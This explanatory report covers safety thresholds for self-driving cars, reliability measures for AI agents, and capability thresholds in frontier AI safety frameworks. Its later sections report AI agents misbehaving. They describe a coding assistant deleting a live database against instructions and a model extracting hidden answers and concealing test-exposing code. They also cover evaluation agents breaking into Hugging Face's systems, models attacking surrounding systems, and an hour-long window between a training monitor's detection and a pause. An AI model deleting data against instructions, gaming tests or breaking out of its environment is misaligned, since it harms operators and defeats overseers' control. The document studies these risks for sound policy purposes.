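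The insurance figures come from a separate study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they help to check the crash figures, which also include collisions that other drivers caused. The two studies agree closely, but both rely on data Waymo supplied about its own driving. An analysis by an outside team with access to the original records would be a stronger check.

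Waymo's later figures are consistent with these results. Its public safety page listed 127 million miles driven by September 2025 and 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

Serious crashes are rare, so any single percentage for the reduction has a wide margin of error. Suppose human drivers would have had 13 serious-injury crashes in a given distance and an automated fleet has two. The reduction is 85%, but the 95% interval, accounting only for chance, is about 44% to 98%. The insurance study found two bodily injury claims, compared with the 26 expected for human drivers from Swiss Re's data, which gives an interval of about 72% to 99%. Even the low end of each range is a substantial improvement on the average driver.

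Britain's proposed standard is a careful and competent driver, which is a higher bar than the average driver. If careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as average ones, a fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have 70% fewer than careful ones. At the bottom of the first range, however, the fleet would have about 12% more serious crashes than careful drivers. Waymo has also compared its system with a model of an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted. The department thinks this model may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions, but warns that findings about one operator may not apply to others or to British roads.

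The record shows much less about deaths. The following figures use Kalra and Paddock's death rate for American drivers.

| Distance | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million miles | 0.6 | 54% |
| 127 million miles | 1.4 | 25% |
| 275 million miles | 3.0 | 5% |

Even a perfect record over 127 million miles would therefore be weak evidence. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than in the cities where Waymo has done most of its driving. The result would also depend on which deaths the test counts. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. This crash would count if the test included every fatal crash involving a Waymo, but not if it included only those caused by the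 Waymo's faulty driving. The regulator has to choose the rule before seeing the results and apply the same rule to human drivers.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the same kinds of crash cause both. This might not hold for an automated system that avoids ordinary collisions but occasionally makes an extreme mistake, such as failing to detect a pedestrian while travelling at high speed.

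### What waiting for safer cars costs

A strict threshold can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled road deaths over several decades under many assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all cases in the short term and in every case in the long term. In some cases the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

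A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how releasing automated cars early can save more lives than waiting for safer ones. Suppose automated cars could take over driving that now causes 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 people a year. If the alternative is to wait ten years for cars that are 90% safer, early release saves 4,000 people in the meantime, even if the early cars never improve. If they improve steadily from 10% to 90% over the decade, early release saves about 20,000. After ten years, both policies lead to the same cars, so waiting saves no extra lives later to offset the earlier deaths.

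This cost-benefit argument depends on knowing how safe the cars are. Before release, nobody could tell a car 10% safer than human drivers from one slightly more dangerous. It would take about 55 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in the death rate with 95% confidence. If the cars were actually 20% more dangerous, releasing them would cause 800 more deaths a year in this example. The case for early release is much stronger for a vehicle that has already shown a large reduction in injuries, as Waymo's has, than for one whose maker only predicts a small reduction.

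Automated cars can also crash in ways that people rarely do. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. A careful driver would have stayed still, but the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A fleet can make mistakes like this and still crash less often than human drivers, so the overall crash rate is not enough to identify them. A useful threshold therefore needs a second part requiring the company to investigate any serious crash that a careful driver would have avoided, however good the overall rate.

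Early release may also change who dies. It might save drivers who would have fallen asleep at the wheel and kill pedestrians who never chose to share the road with automated cars. Britain's rule against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group partly addresses this. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that its system doesn't shift harm in this way, but they are averages for one company in a few cities.

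Loss of trust could reverse RAND's result. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In the invented example, cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 people a year. If early crashes delayed their adoption by more than 1.1 years, the loss would outweigh the gain from releasing cars that stayed only 10% safer. If the early cars improved steadily, the delay would have to be about 5.6 years to cancel the gain. Nobody knows how to predict such a delay, so the size of this effect is the main uncertainty in the argument.

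In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones. This suggests that a threshold just above average would lack public support, even if it were projected to save the most lives. The survey can't show how many people would still want stricter standards if told that the resulting delay would lead to more deaths.

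### Keeping the comparison up to date

A threshold based on human drivers changes as people, roads and ordinary cars change. In January 2026 the British government set a target of 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035. If it meets the target and traffic stays the same, an automated vehicle only as safe as today's average driver would then be nearly three times as dangerous as the average driver. The gap could be smaller if much of the improvement comes from safer roads and cars, which would also protect people around automated vehicles. The regulator should recalculate the human rate every few years and apply the new figure to vehicles already in use.

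A threshold also needs the right data. Consumer Reports asks for the number of miles driven in automated mode, because a crash count means little without the mileage. Companies' reports should also identify the software version and the type of road. Otherwise a company could improve its average by driving more on easy roads, or rely on miles driven by a version it has since replaced.

Britain could soon use such a limit. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that regulations laid before Parliament in April 2026 had created a permit scheme for automated passenger services, so the first fleets can start while ministers finish the wider rules. A permit could let a company run 100 taxis in one city once it has passed the behavioural tests. The company could expand to 1,000 only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its injury rate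 was below the rate for careful drivers on the same roads. Limits on deaths would have to wait for a much larger fleet, and until then the regulator should publish both the number of miles driven and the number needed to apply those limits.

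## Setting reliability thresholds for AI agents

Regulators can measure a self-driving car's safety per mile and compare it with human driving. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, has no such unit. The same agent may look up a fact, rewrite a program and refund a customer within an hour, and its mistakes can range from losing a few cents to destroying a company's records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

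Anyone setting a threshold for an agent therefore has to start by listing the tasks it may do, much as Khlaaf would first define a system's operating conditions. The next step is to choose what to measure on those tasks.

### Five things to measure

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, argue that an agent's average success rate leaves out four properties that safety engineers care about: consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer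 keys.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data.

Consistency matters because agents with the same average success rate can behave differently. One agent might always handle the same 60% of requests and always fail on the rest, so staff could learn which requests to give it. Another might have a 60% chance of success on each request. In five attempts at one request, the second agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time.

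Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging the results. With many attempts per task, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. With only five, the second would score about 0.23 on average, so the study probably makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions. Predictability depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, which involves both calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. An agent with good discrimination is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, so users know which answers to check.

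Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

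The newest models tested also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Another language model judged the violations, so these results also depend on that model's accuracy. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and developers have since released newer models.

The severity score is the weakest part for setting a threshold. It equals 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with one high-severity violation per 1,000 tasks scores 0.999, the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. Rabanser and colleagues treat severity as a hard constraint and keep it out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. A threshold should go further and set a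 separate limit for each class of harm, as aviation does.

Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of supervision if both sometimes fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, but only for a model that never fails, and current agents are far from that.

### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent on the tasks, and fits a curve that estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works.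 Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The older GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models while the 80% horizon hardly changed, so a company that needed 80% success would have gained very little by switching from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

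Few companies would let an agent work alone if it failed one time in five. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through the two published points gives 99% horizons of about 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29 seconds for GPT-5. These figures are unreliable, but they show that a model with a longer 50% horizon can have a shorter 99% horizon.

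The 80% figures are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in an agent's ability can therefore change its horizon a lot.

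In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. It later corrected an error in its method that had affected these estimates. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

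METR also warns that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results. The people whose times it uses were new to each task, so an experienced employee would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks would not predict that result.

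Companies' own records show lower success rates than METR's horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring model training, 35% for launching it and 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

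In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates that extrapolating from METR's results gives task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of that gap, which Naam says could be up to a factor of ten, comes from comparing experienced staff with newcomers. He has good reason to prefer records of real work, but another company's records are a poor substitute for testing an agent on the tasks it will do.

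### What a perfect score would prove

Even a flawless result on one of these test sets would support only a modest claim. By the failure-free rule used for other systems, a perfect score would rule out the following failure rates with 95% confidence:

| Test set | Tasks | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|---|
| All METR tasks | 228 | 1.3% |
| GAIA | 165 | 1.8% |
| METR tasks of eight hours or more | 31 | 9% |
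| τ-bench, without the faulty tasks | 26 | 11% |
| METR's five longest tasks | 5 | 45% |

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. A company that wanted an agent to complete week-long projects with 99% success would learn very little from five tasks.

Repeating the same tasks shows how consistent an agent is on them, but measuring how it handles other tasks requires new ones. Five attempts at each of τ-bench's 26 tasks make 130 trials. If those trials were independent, seeing no failures would rule out failure rates above 2.3% with 95% confidence. But repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

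These limits also apply only to work that resembles the test. A company that needs a failure rate below 2% on its own tasks should test the agent on about 150 of them, drawn at random from its records. If it wants that assurance for each of ten kinds of work, as OpenAI's results suggest it should, it needs about 1,500 tasks.

### Errors in long tasks

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors add up. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing 100 steps is

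0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. If this agent repaired 90% of its errors, it would complete about 90% of the tasks. Errors may also cluster. If 10% of tasks had a 10% error rate per step and the rest had none, the average would still be 1% per step, but the agent would complete 90% of all tasks. The per-step error rate alone is therefore not enough to set a limit for whole tasks.

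METR's horizons suggest that failures cluster. If Claude Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so it failed some fairly short tasks while completing much longer ones. A rule that only limits task length would miss some of an agent's weak points.

Checkpoints help more. Suppose a program checks the work after every 20 steps, catches every error, and sends the agent back to the last checkpoint when it finds one. The agent gets through 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, so it finishes the task with about 22% extra work. This works only if the check is reliable and the steps can be undone.

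### When human review pays

A person can provide the check where a program can't, but at a price. Take an airline agent that mishandles 2% of refund requests. A reviewer costs $5 a request and catches 80% of the mistakes. Review then prevents an average loss of

0.02 × 0.8 × L = 0.016 × L

per request, where L is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs $500, review saves $8 and is worth $5. If it costs $100, review saves only $1.60. The two balance at about $310.

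Even when review is worthwhile, the agent may not be worth using. The reviewer still misses one mistake in every 250 requests. If the agent saves the airline $20 a request compared with an employee, the cost of review and the remaining mistakes cancels that saving when a mistake costs $3,750. The airline should let the agent handle requests alone when a mistake costs less than about $310, have its work reviewed when a mistake costs between $310 and $3,750, and not use it when a mistake costs more.

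These limits are sensitive to the failure rate. If the 2% came from three mistakes in 150 test requests, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Review would then be worth its cost from $125, and the agent would stop being worthwhile at $1,500. A cautious airline would use these lower limits until it had more data.

Review is cheaper if the agent can flag the requests it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it flags 20% of requests, and these contain 70% of its mistakes. Reviewing the flagged requests is then worth the expense if a mistake costs at least about $90, while reviewing the others is worth it only if a mistake costs at least about $830. If a mistake costs $500, the airline could therefore review just the flagged requests. On GAIA, however, agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had not improved, so the airline would have to measure what share of the mistakes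 on its own requests are flagged.

### Actions that nobody can undo

As with other catastrophes, the calculation is unreliable for actions such as deleting the only copy of a database, because it depends on a guessed probability. Suppose the deletion would cost the company $10 million. If the agent does it once in a million tasks, the average loss is $10 a task, so a $5 review is worth paying for. If it does it once in 100 million tasks, the average loss is 10 cents a task, and the review isn't worth it. The average loss is also a poor guide for a company that the first deletion would put out of business.

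A reviewer who reads the agent's work afterwards can reverse a wrong refund but can't bring back a deleted database, so a person has to approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

Making the action reversible is usually better. If the company's software keeps deleted data for 30 days and the agent has no access to the backups, a wrong deletion might cost $500 in staff time, which the review rule can handle. Spending caps and read-only access limit losses in a similar way. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because instructing the model may not be enough, as Replit's assistant showed.

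### Succeeding by forbidden means

A high success rate is weak evidence about what an agent does outside its assigned task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In its intermediate submissions, it also hid programs that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

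METR cautions that the prompts and the test setup can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating also happened in a test, where nobody was hurt. The following month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in a report published in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reports that its safety research grew faster after the incident.

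Such behaviour can raise an agent's success rate. If an agent solves 90% of tasks properly and passes half of the rest by cheating, an automatic scorer gives it 95%. A company that compared only these scores would prefer this agent to an honest one that scored 92%.

Khlaaf distinguishes system requirements from safety requirements. For a self-driving car, a system requirement is to get into the right lane before a turn, and a safety requirement is not to force other drivers to brake harder than a set limit while doing so. A car can meet the first requirement while violating the second. Likewise, an agent's threshold needs a limit on forbidden actions as well as a limit on failed tasks, and testers have to look for forbidden actions in the logs of successful runs too.

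### From a pilot to unattended use

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to ordinary use, with stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. They propose this for future practice and don't give numbers. An outside evaluation doesn't necessarily provide those numbers. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks to study whether the model could speed up AI research, and said it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. AI companies' capability tiers don't set failure rates either.

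A company can use the review calculation to set a failure-rate threshold for its own agent. Review costs more than it saves when the failure rate is below the cost of a review divided by the product of the reviewer's catch rate and the cost of a mistake. With the airline's figures, the threshold is 1.25% for a $500 mistake.

The airline can collect the evidence while people still review the agent's work. Because reviewers miss some mistakes, it needs more tasks than it would with a perfect check. The two effects of the catch rate cancel out, so for 95% confidence the required number of reviewed tasks without a detected mistake is three times the cost of a mistake divided by the cost of a review.

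| Cost of a mistake | Failure rate below which review no longer pays | Reviewed tasks needed without a detected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.25% | 60 |
| $500 | 1.25% | 300 |
| $5,000 | 0.125% | 3,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.0125% | 30,000 |

Like any test that allows no failures, this one often rejects good agents. An agent that mishandles 0.5% of requests is reliable enough to work alone on $500 requests, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 300 reviews without a detected mistake. The airline may therefore prefer a longer trial that allows a few mistakes. The airline should also decide in advance which forbidden actions would end the trial, however few requests the agent had mishandled.

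The airline may never collect enough evidence for requests where mistakes are expensive. If it handles 1,000 requests a month in which a mistake would cost $50,000, it would need two and a half years to record 30,000 without a mistake, and each new version of the model would restart the count. In that case, it should keep a person in charge of those requests and let the agent work alone only where mistakes cost little enough that the airline can collect the evidence it needs.

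## Setting thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

The airline in the previous section needed an agent that made fewer mistakes. But a model that never makes mistakes can still be dangerous, because it may work just as well for someone trying to break into a bank's computers. Mistakes can also do more harm when a model is more capable. An agent that ignores its instructions can do more damage if it knows how to attack a network. Developers of frontier models therefore set limits on what a model can do as well as on how often it fails.

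### Limits on harm and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a rule might let a model add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop. The amount of computing used in training is an even rougher guide to danger than capability, and the paper recommends using it only to pick out models for closer examination, as the EU AI Act does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

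A capability threshold can be a poor proxy for risk. The same skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous if there are many capable criminals or if anyone can use the model, and tests of the model measure neither. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

One proposal is to derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does so, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company would rely mainly on this threshold when making decisions, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

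This method measures different dangers in a common unit. A company that sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

A strict limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, and that regulators check the results. They consider the unreliability of risk estimates the main objection to their proposal, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

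### Deriving a capability threshold

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups each have a 0.01% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss through a cyberattack. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

and the expected loss is $20 million a year. If the limit is one added percentage point, a new model may raise the total to 3%. It can therefore raise each group's chance of success from 0.01% to about 0.015%, an increase of about half.

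To turn this into a limit on ability, an analyst splits the 0.01% into steps. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of attempting such an attack in a given year, a 1% chance of then obtaining a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), and a 10% chance of using the exploit to cause a $1 billion loss. If the model helps only with obtaining the exploit, it reaches the threshold when it raises that chance from 1% to 1.5%.

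Safeguards change the threshold, so the rule should pair each level of ability with the safeguards it requires. If safeguards keep 90% of the groups from getting any help, only 20 groups benefit, and the model could make each of those six times as likely to succeed before reaching the limit. If the safeguards stopped only 80% of the groups, the same model would add two percentage points, twice the limit. The groups that get past the safeguards are probably also the most skilled, which would make the result worse.

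The total risk allowed also depends on whether each danger has its own limit or several share one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer that allowed one percentage point of risk for each of ten kinds of catastrophe could add almost ten points in total.

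The limit is a value judgment, and there is little agreement in other industries about where to set it. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Inputs that nobody can measure well

The permitted increase depends heavily on how likely the groups are to succeed without the model. These are the results for 200 groups and a limit of one added percentage point:

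| Yearly chance of success per group | Yearly chance of at least one loss | How many times higher the model may make each group's chance | Chance of 20 years without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 6 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 1.06 | 2% |

Twenty years without such a loss would be good evidence against the last row but would hardly distinguish the first two. An analyst who chose wrongly between those two could set the threshold much too high or much too low.

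Counting the groups is no easier. Governments have intelligence about criminals and terrorists, while AI companies know their models and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues list this split among the reasons the risk is hard to estimate. A model could also lead more groups to try by making the work easier. A hundred more groups, each with the original 0.01% chance, would use up the whole allowance even if no existing group became more likely to succeed.

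A developer can measure a model's effect on one step of an attack by giving the model to some teams and only ordinary tools to others. But if success is rare, the experiment has to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5% with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 7,700 teams with the model and as many without it. An easier task, at which 20% of teams succeed without the model and 30% with it, would need only about 290 teams in each group. But the developer would then have to assume that the improvement carries over to a real attack.

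Defenders can use the same model. If it made attackers 1.5 times as successful but also helped defenders stop a third of the attacks that would have worked, the two effects would cancel out. Someone who measured only the help to attackers would then block a release that added no risk, but assuming that defenders would keep up might allow a dangerous one.

The inputs are too poor for the derivation to justify a precise threshold, but it can still show that a proposed threshold is far too lax. To do the derivation, whoever sets the threshold also has to write down assumptions that others can correct.

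### What developers have adopted

Developers have widely adopted capability thresholds, but without the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues wanted them to be based on. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if its coverage was moderately good and 100% if it met the highest standard.

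Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall without solving open research problems.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none combined a probability of harm with a severity. Meta scored highest, at 22%, partly because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. xAI, which scored 13%, gave a figure for harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no probability.

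OpenAI scored 16%. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, which could mean a yearly chance of 1% or of one in a million. For a loss of $200 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year in the first case and $200,000 a year in the second.

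The study measures what companies wrote in their policies rather than how safe their models were, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that was far too lax. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. But the finding about probabilities doesn't depend on their scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

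The table below compares three of the policies. The Anthropic column describes the May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues assessed and Anthropic has since replaced. The OpenAI column follows the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Capability thresholds linked to numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL) | Mostly one "Critical Capability Level" per danger, without grades |
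| Evidence | Automated tests, with expert studies where needed | Tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing | Tests, plus outside information such as how fast AI is speeding up research |
| Safeguards | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Detailed for ASL-2, mostly general aims for ASL-3, largely undefined for ASL-4 | Recommended security levels, and measures the company "may" use against misuse |
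| Who decides | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees | Company leadership, with a dedicated executive for risk | Few details (12% for governance) |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model would enable. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human involvement. The framework doesn't put a number on "meaningful", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same test results.

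One of OpenAI's thresholds is numerical. AI self-improvement is Critical if a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only after months of acceleration. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier but vaguer sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

One of the conditions for tracking a danger under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that OpenAI can measure it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this limits the framework to specific, named dangers. OpenAI does study some other dangers, such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, but sets no High or Critical level for them. It makes sense to require measurability when setting a threshold, but not when deciding what to worry about, because being unable to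 test for a danger doesn't make it less serious.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

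The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached a Critical threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds did not yet exist. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached one.

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused one kind of training for models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The largest planned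 training run stayed on hold for longer.

Acting on "cannot rule out" was the right approach, because success on a test of ability is stronger evidence than failure. One working exploit proves that a model can build one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. If a company waits for proof before it adds safeguards, the model lacks them while the company gathers evidence.

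Within weeks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared the model Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led studies, it also escaped a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The evidence was strong, but OpenAI still had to use judgment because the threshold refers to "many" systems.

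It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Some work on Astra continued throughout August, and the largest run restarted on 28 August, four days before the company declared the model Critical. OpenAI could answer that it had set new security requirements by then, and that its duty to halt ended once it had. But the company wrote those requirements while the work was under way, and itself judged whether they were adequate. On 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework.

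The evidence about safeguards was weaker than the evidence about ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework calls for a minimum standard for each safeguard, but the announcement gave none for this result. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals within eight attempts. Other layers might still stop the attack, since separate classifiers check for misuse and OpenAI also looks for it afterwards.

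OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the failure-free rule, 100 tests without an attempt would rule out attempt rates above 3%, but only for this kind of test. OpenAI based the test on misbehaviour already seen in the Hugging Face incident, so a model could pass and still misbehave in a situation nobody had thought to test.

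Monitoring provides a second layer of protection during training. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore have up to an hour to act after the system first detects a problem, so isolating the training environment matters as much as the alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a figure needed for a cost-benefit calculation.

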